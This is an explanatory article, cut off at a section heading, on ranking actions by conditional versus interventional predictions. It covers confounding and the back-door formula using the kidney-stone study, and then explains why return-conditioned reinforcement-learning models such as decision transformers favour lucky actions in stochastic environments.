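# Conditional and interventional predictions as a basis for ranking actions

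## What is the difference between predicting from an action and predicting its effect?

A common way to make decisions is to rank the available actions by their predicted outcomes and take the one with the best prediction. Doctors choose treatments this way, search engines choose advertisements, and reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn to act from rewards) choose moves. The predictions usually come from a model fitted to logged data, which are records of past situations, the actions taken in them, and what followed. The rule, or mixture of rules, that chose those past actions is called the behaviour policy.

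A model can fit such records very well and still rank the actions in the wrong order. The behaviour policy may have kept one action for the easy cases, which makes that action look better than it is. Or the analyst may have looked only at cases that ended well, some of them by luck. People tend to confuse these mistakes because both overstate an action's effect, but they have different causes, and correcting one can leave the other in place.

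Many predictions carry no such risk. In *Causality in machine learning*, Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues give the example of forecasting rain to decide whether to take an umbrella, since carrying one doesn't affect the weather. They contrast this with a mobile-phone company that predicts which customers are about to leave and sends them a special offer. The company cannot tell from its records which customers stayed because of the offer and which would have stayed anyway.

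### Three quantities

A medical study makes a convenient running example. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. Of their patients, 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small puncture in the skin. A treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 cases (78%) and keyhole surgery in 289 (83%). (Shock waves from outside the body did better than either, at 92%, but retellings of the example usually leave them out.)

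In this section, a is the action, x is what the decision-maker knows about the situation, and R is the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The conditional prediction, E[R | a, x], is the average outcome among past cases in situation x where someone took action a. When nothing else is known about a patient, it is 0.78 for open surgery and 0.83 for keyhole surgery.

The interventional prediction, E[R | do(a), x], is the expected average outcome if everyone in situation x received action a, regardless of how the action was previously chosen. For open surgery, this is the expected success rate if all 700 patients had received it. Not all of them did, so the records don't contain this rate, and estimating it requires assumptions.

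The outcome-conditioned action distribution, P(a | x, R = g), runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the cases that ended in some given outcome g and gives the share of them that followed each action. Of the 562 successful operations, 289 were keyhole operations, or 51%. Bayes' rule connects this share to the success rate:

P(a | x, R = g) = P(R = g | a, x) × P(a | x) / P(R = g | x)

So an action can make up most of the successes because it works well, or simply because the behaviour policy chose it often.

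Anyone choosing an action should normally rank the options by interventional prediction, though some decision theorists disagree about certain unusual cases. The chooser wants to know what will follow from setting the action, perhaps for reasons quite unlike those behind past choices. The conditional prediction suits a different task, such as that of an insurance clerk who reads in a file that a patient had keyhole surgery and has to guess how it went. The clerk should use the 83% figure. It is a good guess partly because keyhole surgery was a sign of an easy case, but a surgeon cannot make a case easier by choosing keyhole surgery.

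### Confounders and the back-door formula

The size of the stones at least partly determined whether a case was easy or hard. Surgeons knew the size before they chose an operation, mostly reserved open surgery for large stones, and had less success with large stones whichever operation they used. Stone size is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. In *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, Ge, Cai and colleagues (2026) define a confounder C by two arrows, C → A to the action and C → R to the outcome, in a diagram where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

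The direction of the arrows matters when deciding what to adjust for. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) discussed the 1986 study using a looser definition, under which confounding occurs when exposure and outcome are "strongly associated with a third variable". Charig (1995) quoted this definition in a letter of reply under the same title. Heavy bleeding during an operation could meet it, since one operation might cause more bleeding than the other, and bleeding might force the surgeon to stop early. But the bleeding would then be a result of the choice of operation and could not have been a reason for that choice. Adjusting for bleeding would hide part of the operation's effect.

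The notation do(a), associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for setting the action from outside. On the diagram, this means deleting every arrow that points into the action, fixing the action at a, and leaving everything else unchanged. Stone size still affects success, but it no longer affects which operation a patient gets. The conditional and interventional probabilities are equal in this modified diagram, as *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) explains, but they generally differ in the original.

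How they differ comes down to weights. Let z stand for the confounders. By ordinary probability,

P(r | a) = Σ_z P(r | a, z) P(z | a)

The success rate of an operation is thus an average over kinds of patient, and the weights are the shares of each kind among the people who had that operation. Cutting the arrows breaks the link between z and a, so the weights become the shares in the whole population:

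P(r | do(a)) = Σ_z P(r | a, z) P(z)

This is the back-door formula. If the decision-maker knows x, the same sum applies within x, with weights P(z | x). If x contains every confounder, the conditional and interventional predictions agree.

*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) gives two conditions on z:

1. No variable in z is an effect of the action, direct or indirect.
2. Together, the variables in z block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow into the action.

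Paths of that kind are the "back doors". In the kidney-stone case there is one obvious one, operation ← stone size → success, and comparing only patients with stones of the same size blocks it. (Ge and colleagues write the same sum with z ranging over all other variables causally upstream of the outcome. Read literally, that would sweep in the bleeding, so the two conditions are a safer guide.)

Adjusting for every variable in the records can bias the estimate of an action's effect. When two variables have a common effect, called a collider, looking only at cases where the collider takes a particular value can create an association between its causes. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) warns that adjusting for a collider can open a path that was previously blocked. It also gives an example of a harmless adjustment that breaks the first condition, so the conditions are sufficient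 for the formula but not necessary. The more common problem is a confounder that nobody recorded. As *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) points out, the analyst cannot condition on such a confounder to block the path.

The records also have to contain some cases of every action at every value of z, because the formula uses a success rate for each combination.

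### The kidney stones, worked through

The abstract of the 1986 study gives only the totals. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) give the counts by stone size in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* and credit them to two tables in the original paper. These counts add up to the totals in the abstract.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
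| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |
| Both | 315 of 357 (88%) | 247 of 343 (72%) | 562 of 700 (80%) |

Open surgery did better on small stones and better on large stones, and worse overall. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. The arithmetic behind it is not very mysterious. Only 25% of the open-surgery patients had small stones, against 77% of the keyhole patients, so the overall rates are averages with very different weights:

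- Open surgery: 0.931 × 0.249 + 0.730 × 0.751 = 0.780
- Keyhole surgery: 0.867 × 0.771 + 0.688 × 0.229 = 0.826

The back-door formula gives both operations the same mix of patients. Of all 700, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%):

- Open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- Keyhole surgery: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

The conditional predictions favour keyhole surgery, 83% to 78%, but the interventional predictions favour open surgery by almost exactly the same figures. (*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* gives 0.832 and 0.782, the values obtained by rounding the success rates first.) Bottou and colleagues point out that a hospital that switched everyone to keyhole surgery because of the totals would have a lower success rate than it expected.

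This all assumes that stone size is the only confounder, and there is no strong reason to believe that. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the patients did not come from a randomised trial. In *Confounding*, an essay on his website, Léon Bottou suggests that another confounder could be whether an experienced surgeon was available, which could have affected both the choice of operation and how well it went. If it did, the ranking might flip again, and nothing in the table could rule this out. Bottou also states the assumption that the way success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure stays the same when the rule for choosing procedures changes.

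The original data give a more specific reason for caution. In *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention*, Loukas and Chung (2023) divide open surgery by type of operation, but leave out ureterolithotomy because it lacks cases at one of the stone sizes. The types they list account for all 263 large stones but only 44 of the 87 small ones, and 38 of those 44 operations succeeded. By subtraction, the other 43 small-stone operations were ureterolithotomies, and all of them succeeded. A ureterolithotomy removes a stone from the ureter, the tube that drains the kidney, so the stone's location may have mattered as well as its size. Without those 43 patients, open surgery's success rate for small stones falls from 93% to 86.4%, slightly below keyhole surgery's 86.7%. Redoing the back-door sum on the remaining 657 patients gives about 79% for open surgery and 77% for keyhole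 surgery, and open surgery's remaining lead comes entirely from the large stones.

The sample is also small. With all 700 patients, a rough 95% interval for the adjusted gap of 5.4 percentage points runs from about 1 point in favour of keyhole surgery to 12 points in favour of open surgery. So the example shows how a ranking can reverse, but it is weaker evidence about which operation was better in 1986. R also records only whether the stones went away. Charig and colleagues estimated that open surgery cost £3,500 and keyhole surgery £1,861, and a hospital might reasonably want to include that cost in the outcome.

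### Why an accurate model can still rank wrongly

An ordinary test of predictive accuracy would not reveal the problem. Such a test usually fits the model to some of the records and compares its predictions with the outcomes in the rest, but the same behaviour policy produced both sets. A model that uses only the type of operation and predicts 78% for open surgery and 83% for keyhole surgery will be about right, on average, for further patients from the same hospitals, as long as the surgeons keep choosing operations as before.

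The test can even give the wrong model a better score. Suppose a second model predicts the adjusted figures, 83% for open surgery and 78% for keyhole surgery. Its mean squared error on the 700 actual outcomes is 0.160, compared with 0.158 for the first model. The difference is tiny, but a team that chose its model by this score would choose the one that ranks the two surgeries in the wrong order (again supposing that stone size is the only confounder).

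Bottou and colleagues describe a case from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing used a model to estimate the chance that a user would click on each advertisement, and placed the advertisements partly by that estimate. The question was whether the estimate for the second advertisement on a page should take account of the estimate for the top one. In a sample of 4,000 pages, users clicked on the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the top one had a high estimate and 6.2% when it had a low one. Splitting the pages by the second advertisement's own estimate reversed the difference. Where that estimate was low, the click rate was 4.8% with a high estimate for the top advertisement and 5.1% with a low one. Where it was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%.

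Bottou and colleagues' explanation is that users who are looking to buy something click more on every advertisement, so the user's intention confounds the comparison. Adding the new input would probably make the model more accurate. But it would also lower the estimates for second advertisements on pages where users want to buy, and Bing would then move some of those advertisements to the sidebar, where fewer people click. They expected the net result to be "probably a loss of clicks and a loss of money", so a more accurate model could lead to worse decisions. They based this on three hours of logs and had not run the experiment, and they add that unknown confounders might completely reverse the conclusion.

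Muralidharan and colleagues report a related weakness in large prediction systems. Engineers test these systems on fresh data, which guards against memorising particular records, but the systems still fit the distribution of cases that past decisions produced. A news site that recommends the stories it expects people to read will have few records of interesting stories it didn't recommend or dull stories it did recommend. It needs those records to learn how a recommendation affects whether people read a story. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that a model that correctly described how the data arose would not have this problem, but that every real model is partly wrong.

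### Selecting on the outcome is a separate error

The kidney-stone totals are misleading because of a confounder. They include all 700 patients, whether or not treatment succeeded, so the error doesn't come from selecting cases by outcome.

Selecting cases by their outcome can mislead even when there is no confounder. Suppose stone size was the only confounder. Among patients with small stones, the conditional and interventional predictions then agree, with a success rate of 93% for open surgery and 87% for keyhole surgery. Yet 234 of the 315 successes, or 74%, followed keyhole surgery, because surgeons had used it on small stones about three times as often as open surgery. Someone who studied only the successes and copied the most common operation would choose the one with the lower success rate.

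Luck can have the same effect even when both actions are equally common. Suppose a coin toss decides between an action that always pays 60 and a gamble that pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The averages are 60 and 10, and the coin rules out any confounder, but every case that paid 100 followed the gamble. The collider problem arises again because the payoff is a common effect of the action and luck, so selecting cases by payoff associates the gamble with good luck. This matters for return-conditioned models, which learn from past records which actions went with a high return (the total reward collected) and then choose actions by conditioning on a high return.

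Confounding and selection by outcome need different remedies. Randomising the choice of action removes all confounders, including unknown ones, which is why Bottou and colleagues regard it as arguably the only correct solution to confounding. It doesn't correct the error of looking only at the payoffs of 100, because the coin had already randomised the choice in that example. Averaging over every case, good and bad, corrects that error but doesn't remove confounding, since the 1986 totals were already averages over every case and were still confounded.

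## Why does asking which actions preceded success favour lucky ones?

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 10 or accept a gamble that pays 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble pays 1 on average, so the guaranteed 10 is much better. The agent has records of 2,000 earlier choices, each decided by a coin toss, so about 1,000 were gambles, and about ten of those paid 100. If the agent looks up the cases that ended in 100 and copies what people did in them, it will gamble every time, because the guaranteed option never pays 100.

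As in the earlier coin-toss example, there is no confounder. The lookup itself causes the error, because it keeps the ten gambles that won and discards the 990 that lost, which are the evidence against gambling. Whether the agent chooses well depends on which outcome it looks up. It would have chosen well by looking up cases with an outcome of 10, but the natural choice is the highest outcome on record, which here leads it to gamble.

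Return-conditioned models do much the same thing with a neural network in place of the lookup.

### How a return-conditioned model works

Most reinforcement-learning methods estimate action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a stated policy, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, which reverses this prediction. The network receives a state and a desired return and outputs an action. Kumar, Peng and Levine published a similar idea, reward-conditioned policies, in the same year.

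Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, attribute the appeal of upside-down learning mainly to stability. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and its results are hard to replicate. Supervised learning, where a network learns to reproduce recorded answers, is more stable and improves with more data and computing power. Upside-down learning is supervised because the log already records what the agent did in each situation and the return that followed. It can also use bad episodes, since an episode that earned 3 may be a good example of how to earn 3, even if it is a poor example of how to earn 100.

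The 2019 methods learned online, from new episodes that the agent kept producing. Chen, Lu and colleagues applied the idea to a fixed set of logged data in *Decision Transformer* (2021). Their model uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so it can read the history of returns, states and actions as well as the current state. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues then gathered this model and its relatives into one framework in *RvS* (2021), short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. In that framework the model can condition on a goal state or on the average reward over the rest of the episode. (They compute the average as if every episode ran to the maximum length, so one that stops early earns nothing for the steps it missed.)

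Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, describe how a decision transformer learns from logged episodes:

1. At every step of every episode, add up the rewards from that step to the end. This sum is the return-to-go, the "RTG" of their title.
2. Write the episode as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action, and cut it into windows of k steps.
3. Train the network to predict each action from the items that precede it in the window. If the actions are separate options, the training loss penalises the network for giving the logged action a low probability. If they are continuous, like the force on a robot's joint, the loss is the squared error.

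Nobody knows the return-to-go of an episode that hasn't happened yet, so in use the user supplies a target in its place. The network reads the target and the starting state and outputs an action. The environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step:

target now = initial target − rewards received so far

An agent that starts with a target return of 10 and receives a reward of 3 continues with a target of 7. This matches the training data, where the return-to-go also fell by the amount of each reward.

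*Decision Transformer* illustrates the method with a search for the shortest path through a small graph. The training data are random walks, some of which never reach the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the return-to-go at a node is minus the number of steps left in the walk. When the user asks for the largest possible return at each node, the model produces shortest paths, even though it was trained only on random walks. Luck doesn't affect where a move leads in this graph. Each edge always leads to the same node, so if a walk reached the goal in two steps, the same route will always take two steps.

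### What the model learns from unlimited data

Consider all the logged steps that share a state s and a later return g, and let p(a) be the fraction of them in which the agent took action a. If the network gives action a the probability q(a), its average loss on these steps is

−Σ_a p(a) log q(a)

This sum is smallest when q(a) = p(a) for every action. A flexible enough network with unlimited data will therefore output exactly the logged frequencies, P(a | s, g). This is the outcome-conditioned action distribution again, with the state s as the situation. (With squared error, the network learns the average action under this distribution instead.) Bayes' rule breaks the distribution down as before:

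P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy took action a in state s. P(g | s, a) is the probability that the return was exactly g after that action, and P(g | s) is that probability averaged over the behaviour policy's actions. For continuous returns, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities in place of P(g | s, a) and P(g | s).

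To see how the model ranks two actions a and b, divide one formula by the other. The denominator P(g | s) is the same for both and cancels:

P(a | s, g) / P(b | s, g) = [β(a | s) / β(b | s)] × [P(g | s, a) / P(g | s, b)]

So the model ranks actions by how often the behaviour policy chose them, times the chance that they led to exactly the return g. The expected return, Σ_g g × P(g | s, a), sums over every return the action might produce, but the model's ranking uses only one of the chances in that sum. Suppose that losing the gamble in the opening example gave a return of −1,000,000 instead of 0. The expected return of gambling would fall sharply, but the model's ranking for a target of 100 would stay the same, because the gamble would still have a 1% chance of returning 100.

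Keyhole surgery accounted for 74% of the successes on small kidney stones, despite its lower success rate, because of the factor β(a | s). Choosing between the two actions by coin toss makes that factor equal for both. Even then, the chance of hitting g can be higher for the worse action.

In longer episodes, P(g | s, a) also depends on what the behaviour policy did afterwards. A good first action followed by poor ones will rarely have led to a high return. The model can therefore underrate an action because of the policy's later mistakes, as well as overrate it because of luck.

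Lowering the target as rewards arrive doesn't prevent any of these problems, and it can cause odd behaviour of its own. Suppose each round of a two-round game offers a certain 5 or a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and all the logged actions were chosen by coin toss. The best plan is to take the certain 5 twice, for a total of 10. With a target of 10, the model does so about 85% of the time. Otherwise it opens with a gamble, because some logged episodes reached 10 through one winning gamble and one losing one.

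If that opening gamble fails, the target is still 10 with one round left. Only a gamble can reach it, so the model gambles again. If the opening gamble wins, the target drops to 0. Only a losing gamble ever ended a final round with exactly 0, so the model gambles again, forgoing a guaranteed 5. Its average over the whole game is about 8.8.

### The gambling game

Paster, McIlraith and Ba designed a one-move game that isolates the problem (*You Can't Count on Luck*, 2022). The behaviour policy picked each of the game's three actions a third of the time.

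| Action | Payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a0 | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| a1 | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| a2 | always 1 | 1 |

The right choice is a2, since the other two lose money on average. Take 600 logged episodes, 200 for each action, and set the target to 1. The episodes that returned 1 are all 200 plays of a2 and the 100 winning plays of a1. The model therefore chooses a1 a third of the time and a2 two-thirds of the time, and its average is

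1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

The user asked for a return of 1, which was available with certainty, yet the model loses money. The 100 plays of a1 that lost 6 do not affect the answer because their return was not 1.

Paster and colleagues work out the result for each return in the data:

| Target return | Action chosen | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | always a0 | −5 |
| 1 | a1 one-third, a2 two-thirds | −0.17 |
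| −6 | always a1 | −2.5 |
| −15 | always a0 | −5 |

The behaviour policy's average return is (−5 − 2.5 + 1) / 3, or −2.17. With a target of 1, the model improves on this by 2 points but is still 1.17 short of what a2 would give. With the highest target, 5, it does far worse than the random play it learned from. The model chooses a0 whether the target is the best return in the data or the worst, because a0 produced both.

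The −0.17 applies to an agent that samples its action from the learned distribution. If the agent always took the most probable action, it would choose a2 at a target of 1 and get a perfect score. But this fix depends on the mix of actions in the log. Only half of the plays of a1 returned 1, so if the behaviour policy had chosen a1 more than twice as often as a2, a1 would be the most probable action at that target. The fix also doesn't help with a target of 5, where a0 is the only candidate.

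Paster and colleagues trained a decision transformer on 100,000 steps of random play in this game. Its best average score was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs, which is close to the value from the formula. A standard method based on action values scored 1 when trained on the same data.

They trace the failure to the picture of the game that remains after conditioning. Among the episodes that returned 5, a0 never loses. No policy could generate that set of episodes in the real game, so it makes little sense to treat them as demonstrations by an expert. (Their own repair, ESPER, conditions on average returns over groups of episodes.)

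Paster and colleagues saw the same thing in Connect Four, a game with more moves. The opponent usually played optimally but, 20% of the time, didn't play in the rightmost column. The return-conditioned agent sometimes played as though the opponent would leave that column alone. The log includes both wins that depended on the opponent's lapse and wins by good play, and records the same return for both.

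### When conditioning on return does work

The graph example worked because nothing in it was random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They consider episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so a return lies between 0 and H. Write f(s) for the target in state s, s₁ for the starting state, and J for the expected return of the model when it acts on these targets. The theorem assumes unlimited data and has three conditions:

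1. Return coverage. From every starting state, a fraction of at least α of the logged episodes achieved exactly the target return f(s₁).
2. Near-determinism. In every state, each action has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the chance of anything else happening is at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
3. A consistent target. After each step the target falls by the reward just received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r, where s′ is the next state and r the reward.

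Under these conditions, the return falls short of the target by a limited amount:

E[f(s₁)] − J ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The decision transformer's subtraction rule takes care of the third condition. The other two depend on the environment and the log.

The bound depends on the ratio ε/α, where ε is the probability that something unusual happens on a given step and α is the fraction of episodes that reach the target. Among the episodes that reach the target, the share with an unusual event on that step can be as large as ε/α. Conditioning on reaching the target can therefore make a rare fluke common, and more so as the target gets rarer. If only 1% of episodes reach the target and flukes happen 1% of the time, every one of those successes may have been a fluke. The bound also includes a factor of H², roughly because a fluke can happen on any of H steps and can reduce the return by up to H.

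When ε is 0, the right-hand side is 0. If the target is also the best achievable expected return from each starting state, and some logged episodes reached it, the model is optimal. This result applies to many problems because the starting states can still vary at random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues have robotics in mind, where a machine may start in many positions but respond predictably to each command.

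Even a little randomness weakens the guarantee quickly. The shortfall can't exceed H, so the bound is informative only if ε × (1/α + 2) × H is less than 1. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a target that a tenth of the logged episodes reached, ε has to be below about 1 in 12,000. This is a worst-case bound, and a model may do much better in a particular environment. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues use very small games to show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in general.

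One of these games has the same structure as the opening example. An agent chooses between a certain return of 1 − ε and a gamble that returns 1 with probability ε, and the behaviour policy chose each option half the time. With ε = 0.1, the choice is between a certain 0.9 and a 10% chance of 1. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model always gambles and averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 solves the problem, as asking for 10 does in the opening example. A user could discover this by trying several targets and measuring the results, but that requires running the policy in the real environment, which learning from logged data is often meant to avoid.

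### A game that no target repairs

In another of their games, no choice of target gives the right answer. Both actions pay either 1 or 0. The good action pays 1 with probability 1 − ε, and the bad action pays 1 with probability ε. The behaviour policy was poor, so it chose the good action only a fraction ε of the time. With ε = 0.1, a thousand logged cases look like this:

| | Paid 1 | Paid 0 | Total |
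|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bad action | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The data contain only returns of 0 and 1, so no other target return has any examples. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model chooses each action half the time, because each has 90 successes in the data. Its average return is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the user asks for 0, the model chooses the bad action 810 times out of 820, and its average return is about 0.11.

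With a target of 1, the model averages 0.5. This is better than the behaviour policy's 0.18 but 0.4 below the best policy, which always takes the good action and averages 0.9. The theorem's conditions hold here, with α = 0.18 and H = 1. Its bound allows a shortfall of up to about 0.76 from the target, and the actual shortfall is 0.5.

These records are enough to show which action is better. The good action succeeded in 90 of 100 cases and the other in 90 of 900, so the good action's success rate is nine times as high. These rates estimate each action's expected return because they include both successes and failures. The return-conditioned model compares only the number of successes, which is 90 for both actions, and doesn't account for how often each action was taken.

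Taking the most probable action doesn't help this time, because the two actions tie. A small change in the behaviour policy would also break the tie. If it had chosen the bad action 95% of the time, the table would show 45 successes for the good action and 95 for the bad one, making the bad action more probable given success. Making the environment more predictable doesn't help either if the behaviour policy gets worse at the same rate. As ε shrinks towards 0 in this game, each action becomes almost certain to give its usual result, yet the model still chooses the bad action half of the time, because α shrinks along with ε and the ratio ε/α stays near one half.

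A related method sorts the episodes by return and imitates the top few per cent. The original decision-transformer work used it as a baseline, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove much the same bounds for it. Its results depend on the cut-off. In the opening example, the top 1% of the 2,000 records would be the ten winning gambles and ten of the certain 10s, so an imitator would gamble half of the time. The top 50% would be the same ten gambles and 990 certain 10s, so an imitator would hardly ever gamble. In the game with the tie, imitating the successes gives the same even split as a target of 1.

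### Why more data does not help

More data makes the estimate of P(a | s, g) more accurate, but that doesn't help if P(a | s, g) is the wrong quantity to estimate. Whether the gambling game is played 600 times or 600 million, about a third of the episodes that return 1 will be winning plays of a1. Paster and colleagues checked this by training the return-conditioned agent on different amounts of data, and its performance didn't improve with more of it.

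A bigger network has the same limitation, since it can only come closer to the same distribution. Brandfonbrener and colleagues separately bound the gap between a model trained on finite data and the ideal model, which matches P(a | s, g) exactly. Their bound shrinks with the fourth root of the dataset's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. In the games above, a bigger network and more data would bring the model closer to a policy that gambles.

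Another type of failure could be reduced in principle with more data, but the amount needed is impractically large. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic environment with two possible first actions. The better one leads to a state where the agent can earn 1 per step, but the behaviour policy makes the move that earns it only a tenth of the time. The worse one leads to a state where the agent can earn only 0.5 per step, but the behaviour policy makes the right move half of the time. The chance of a total return of k falls off like 0.1^k after the better action and like 0.25^k after the worse one. A target return of 3 is therefore about 16 times as likely after the worse action.

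Only a target return above H/2 rules out the worse action, because that action yields 0.5 per step and so at most H/2 over an episode of H steps. But the chance that a logged episode achieves any particular return that high is at most 1 in 10^(H/2). With 20-step episodes, it would take roughly ten billion episodes to see one example. The model's error here comes from lucky streaks in the behaviour policy's choice of actions rather than in the environment.

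Methods based on dynamic programming avoid this. They calculate action values one step at a time, adding each reward to the estimated value of the next state, so they can combine good steps from different episodes even if the log contains no complete good episode. The log must cover the states and actions that a good policy would visit, and the network must meet some fairly technical conditions, but these methods don't need a nearly deterministic environment or a user who knows the right target.

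### How benchmarks hid the problem

Decision transformers did well in earlier tests, even though a three-action game is enough to break the method. According to Paster and colleagues, the usual tests hid this weakness. Researchers had tested the method mainly on Atari video games and on simulated robots that learn to walk or run, which are deterministic or close to it. In such environments, an agent can repeat a sequence of actions that worked once and expect it to work again. A high return in the log is then good evidence that the actions were good, because little or no luck was involved.

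Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared return-conditioned models with methods based on dynamic programming, using datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from logged data. They note that none of the tasks they used has random dynamics. The return-conditioned models still did worse on most of the datasets. The gap was widest in a maze task where the behaviour policy had wandered a great deal, so a good policy had to join pieces of different episodes. Return-conditioned models did well on a task with human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, where the behaviour was already good but could still be improved somewhat.

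In another, simpler test, a point moves around a plane with the goal in the centre, and the log comes from a random walk that tends towards the top right. Return-conditioned models performed well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, but failed to achieve a positive return when a ring of negative reward surrounded it. A random walk that reached the goal had usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so the log contained hardly any episodes with a positive return for the models to learn from. These results come from three training runs per method, but the differences are in the direction the theory predicts. They concern return coverage, though. Neither this test nor the benchmark tasks had random dynamics, so good benchmark scores are very weak evidence of how a model copes with luck.

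The two groups differ on how much this matters in real tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return conditioning is "fundamentally limited" as a general method but an excellent practical choice where its requirements hold, and they believe that many real tasks qualify. Dynamic programming with deep networks is often unstable and hard to debug, so a simple alternative is valuable. Paster and colleagues think that many real tasks are stochastic, such as holding a conversation, driving a car and navigating unfamiliar surroundings. They add that a task can be random from the agent's point of view just because the agent can't see everything that matters. Neither group counts how many tasks are of each kind. Paster and colleagues seem to be right about tasks like driving, because the theorem allows so little randomness over a long episode.

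### How users set the target in 2026

The theorem requires a target that a reasonable share of the logged episodes achieved, but Wang and colleagues report that users generally set the initial target above the maximum theoretical return, to push the model towards episodes with higher rewards. They also say that a target much too high or much too low harms performance.

When the target exceeds every return in the log, P(g | s) is 0 and the Bayes formula is undefined, since it divides zero by zero. The theorem doesn't help either, because α is 0. The model's output then depends on how the network extrapolates. In a deterministic task this may be harmless, because the network will probably treat an impossible target much like the highest return in the log, and the actions that led to that return are worth copying. But in the opening example, the same extrapolation from a target of 110 would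 make the model choose the gamble. In the gambling game, a target of 6 would most likely produce a0 and an average loss of 5.

Wang and colleagues propose SlimDT, which changes where the target enters the network. A standard decision transformer gives the return-to-go its own place in the sequence at every step. SlimDT blends it into the representation of the state, which makes the sequence a third shorter and, by their estimate, cuts the running time to about four-ninths of the original. Training and use are otherwise the same, so the user still picks a target and the program still subtracts each reward from it. They cite ESPER and other remedies for randomness in their review of earlier work, but SlimDT learns from the ordinary return of each episode. Even with unlimited data, it would still be approximating P(a | s, g). They tested it on D4RL's simulated walking robots and robot hands,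 so its good scores don't show whether it would take the certain 10.

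## Can imitating success make a policy worse?

In the game where the two actions tied, imitating the successes raised the average payoff from 0.18 to 0.5, though it did not find the best policy. Russo (2026) proves a general result of this kind in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. If success is a yes-or-no event and the user wants to maximise its chance, exact success conditioning never lowers that chance. "Exact" means that the new policy chooses each action as often as it occurred among the past successes, as a perfect model with unlimited data would. Russo also assumes that the behaviour policy chose its actions using only the recorded state, which may include the whole history of the episode.

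This result is correct, and so is the one in the example where an agent copied the winning gambles and gave up a guaranteed 10. They seem to contradict each other because success is defined differently in each.

### Why the success rate cannot fall

Take a single state. The behaviour policy chooses action a with probability β(a), and Q(a) is the chance of success after that action if the behaviour policy also makes all the later choices. Let V be the average of Q(a) over the behaviour policy's actions, which is its overall success rate from this state. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy is

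π₊(a) = β(a) × Q(a) / V

An action that succeeds more often than average therefore gains probability, and one that succeeds less often loses it. The success rate under the new probabilities is

Σ_a π₊(a) Q(a) = Σ_a β(a) Q(a)² / V

The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the gap between them is the variance. So the new rate is at least V² / V = V, and the relative improvement is

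(new rate − V) / V = Var(Q) / V²

Russo calls the right-hand side the action-influence. It is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, or if every action succeeds equally often.

The same quantity also measures how far the policy moves. The chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one is

χ² = Σ_a β(a) × (π₊(a) / β(a) − 1)²

Since π₊(a) / β(a) equals Q(a) / V, this sum also equals Var(Q) / V². The relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are therefore equal at every state.

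In a longer episode, the agent also follows the new policy at later steps. This cannot reduce the improvement, because the chance of success from each later state has also risen or stayed the same. The true relative improvement from a state is therefore at least its action-influence.

The guarantee is older than Russo's paper. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021), Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues studied the same update with positive expected returns in place of success rates. They proved that it never lowers the expected return from any state, and that repeating it leads to the best policy, provided the policy can represent any set of probabilities. Russo adds the three-way identity and an account of what the update optimises.

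The word "exact" should be taken literally, because the theorem covers an agent that samples from the learned probabilities but not one that always takes the most probable action. In the kidney stone example, suppose again that stone size was the only confounder. Surgeons used open surgery on 24.4% of the small stones, and it made up 25.7% of the successes on small stones. A hospital that raised its share of open surgery to 25.7% would raise its success rate on small stones from 88.2% to 88.3%. Always using keyhole surgery, the most common operation among the successes, would lower the rate to 86.7%.

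### The optimisation problem behind it

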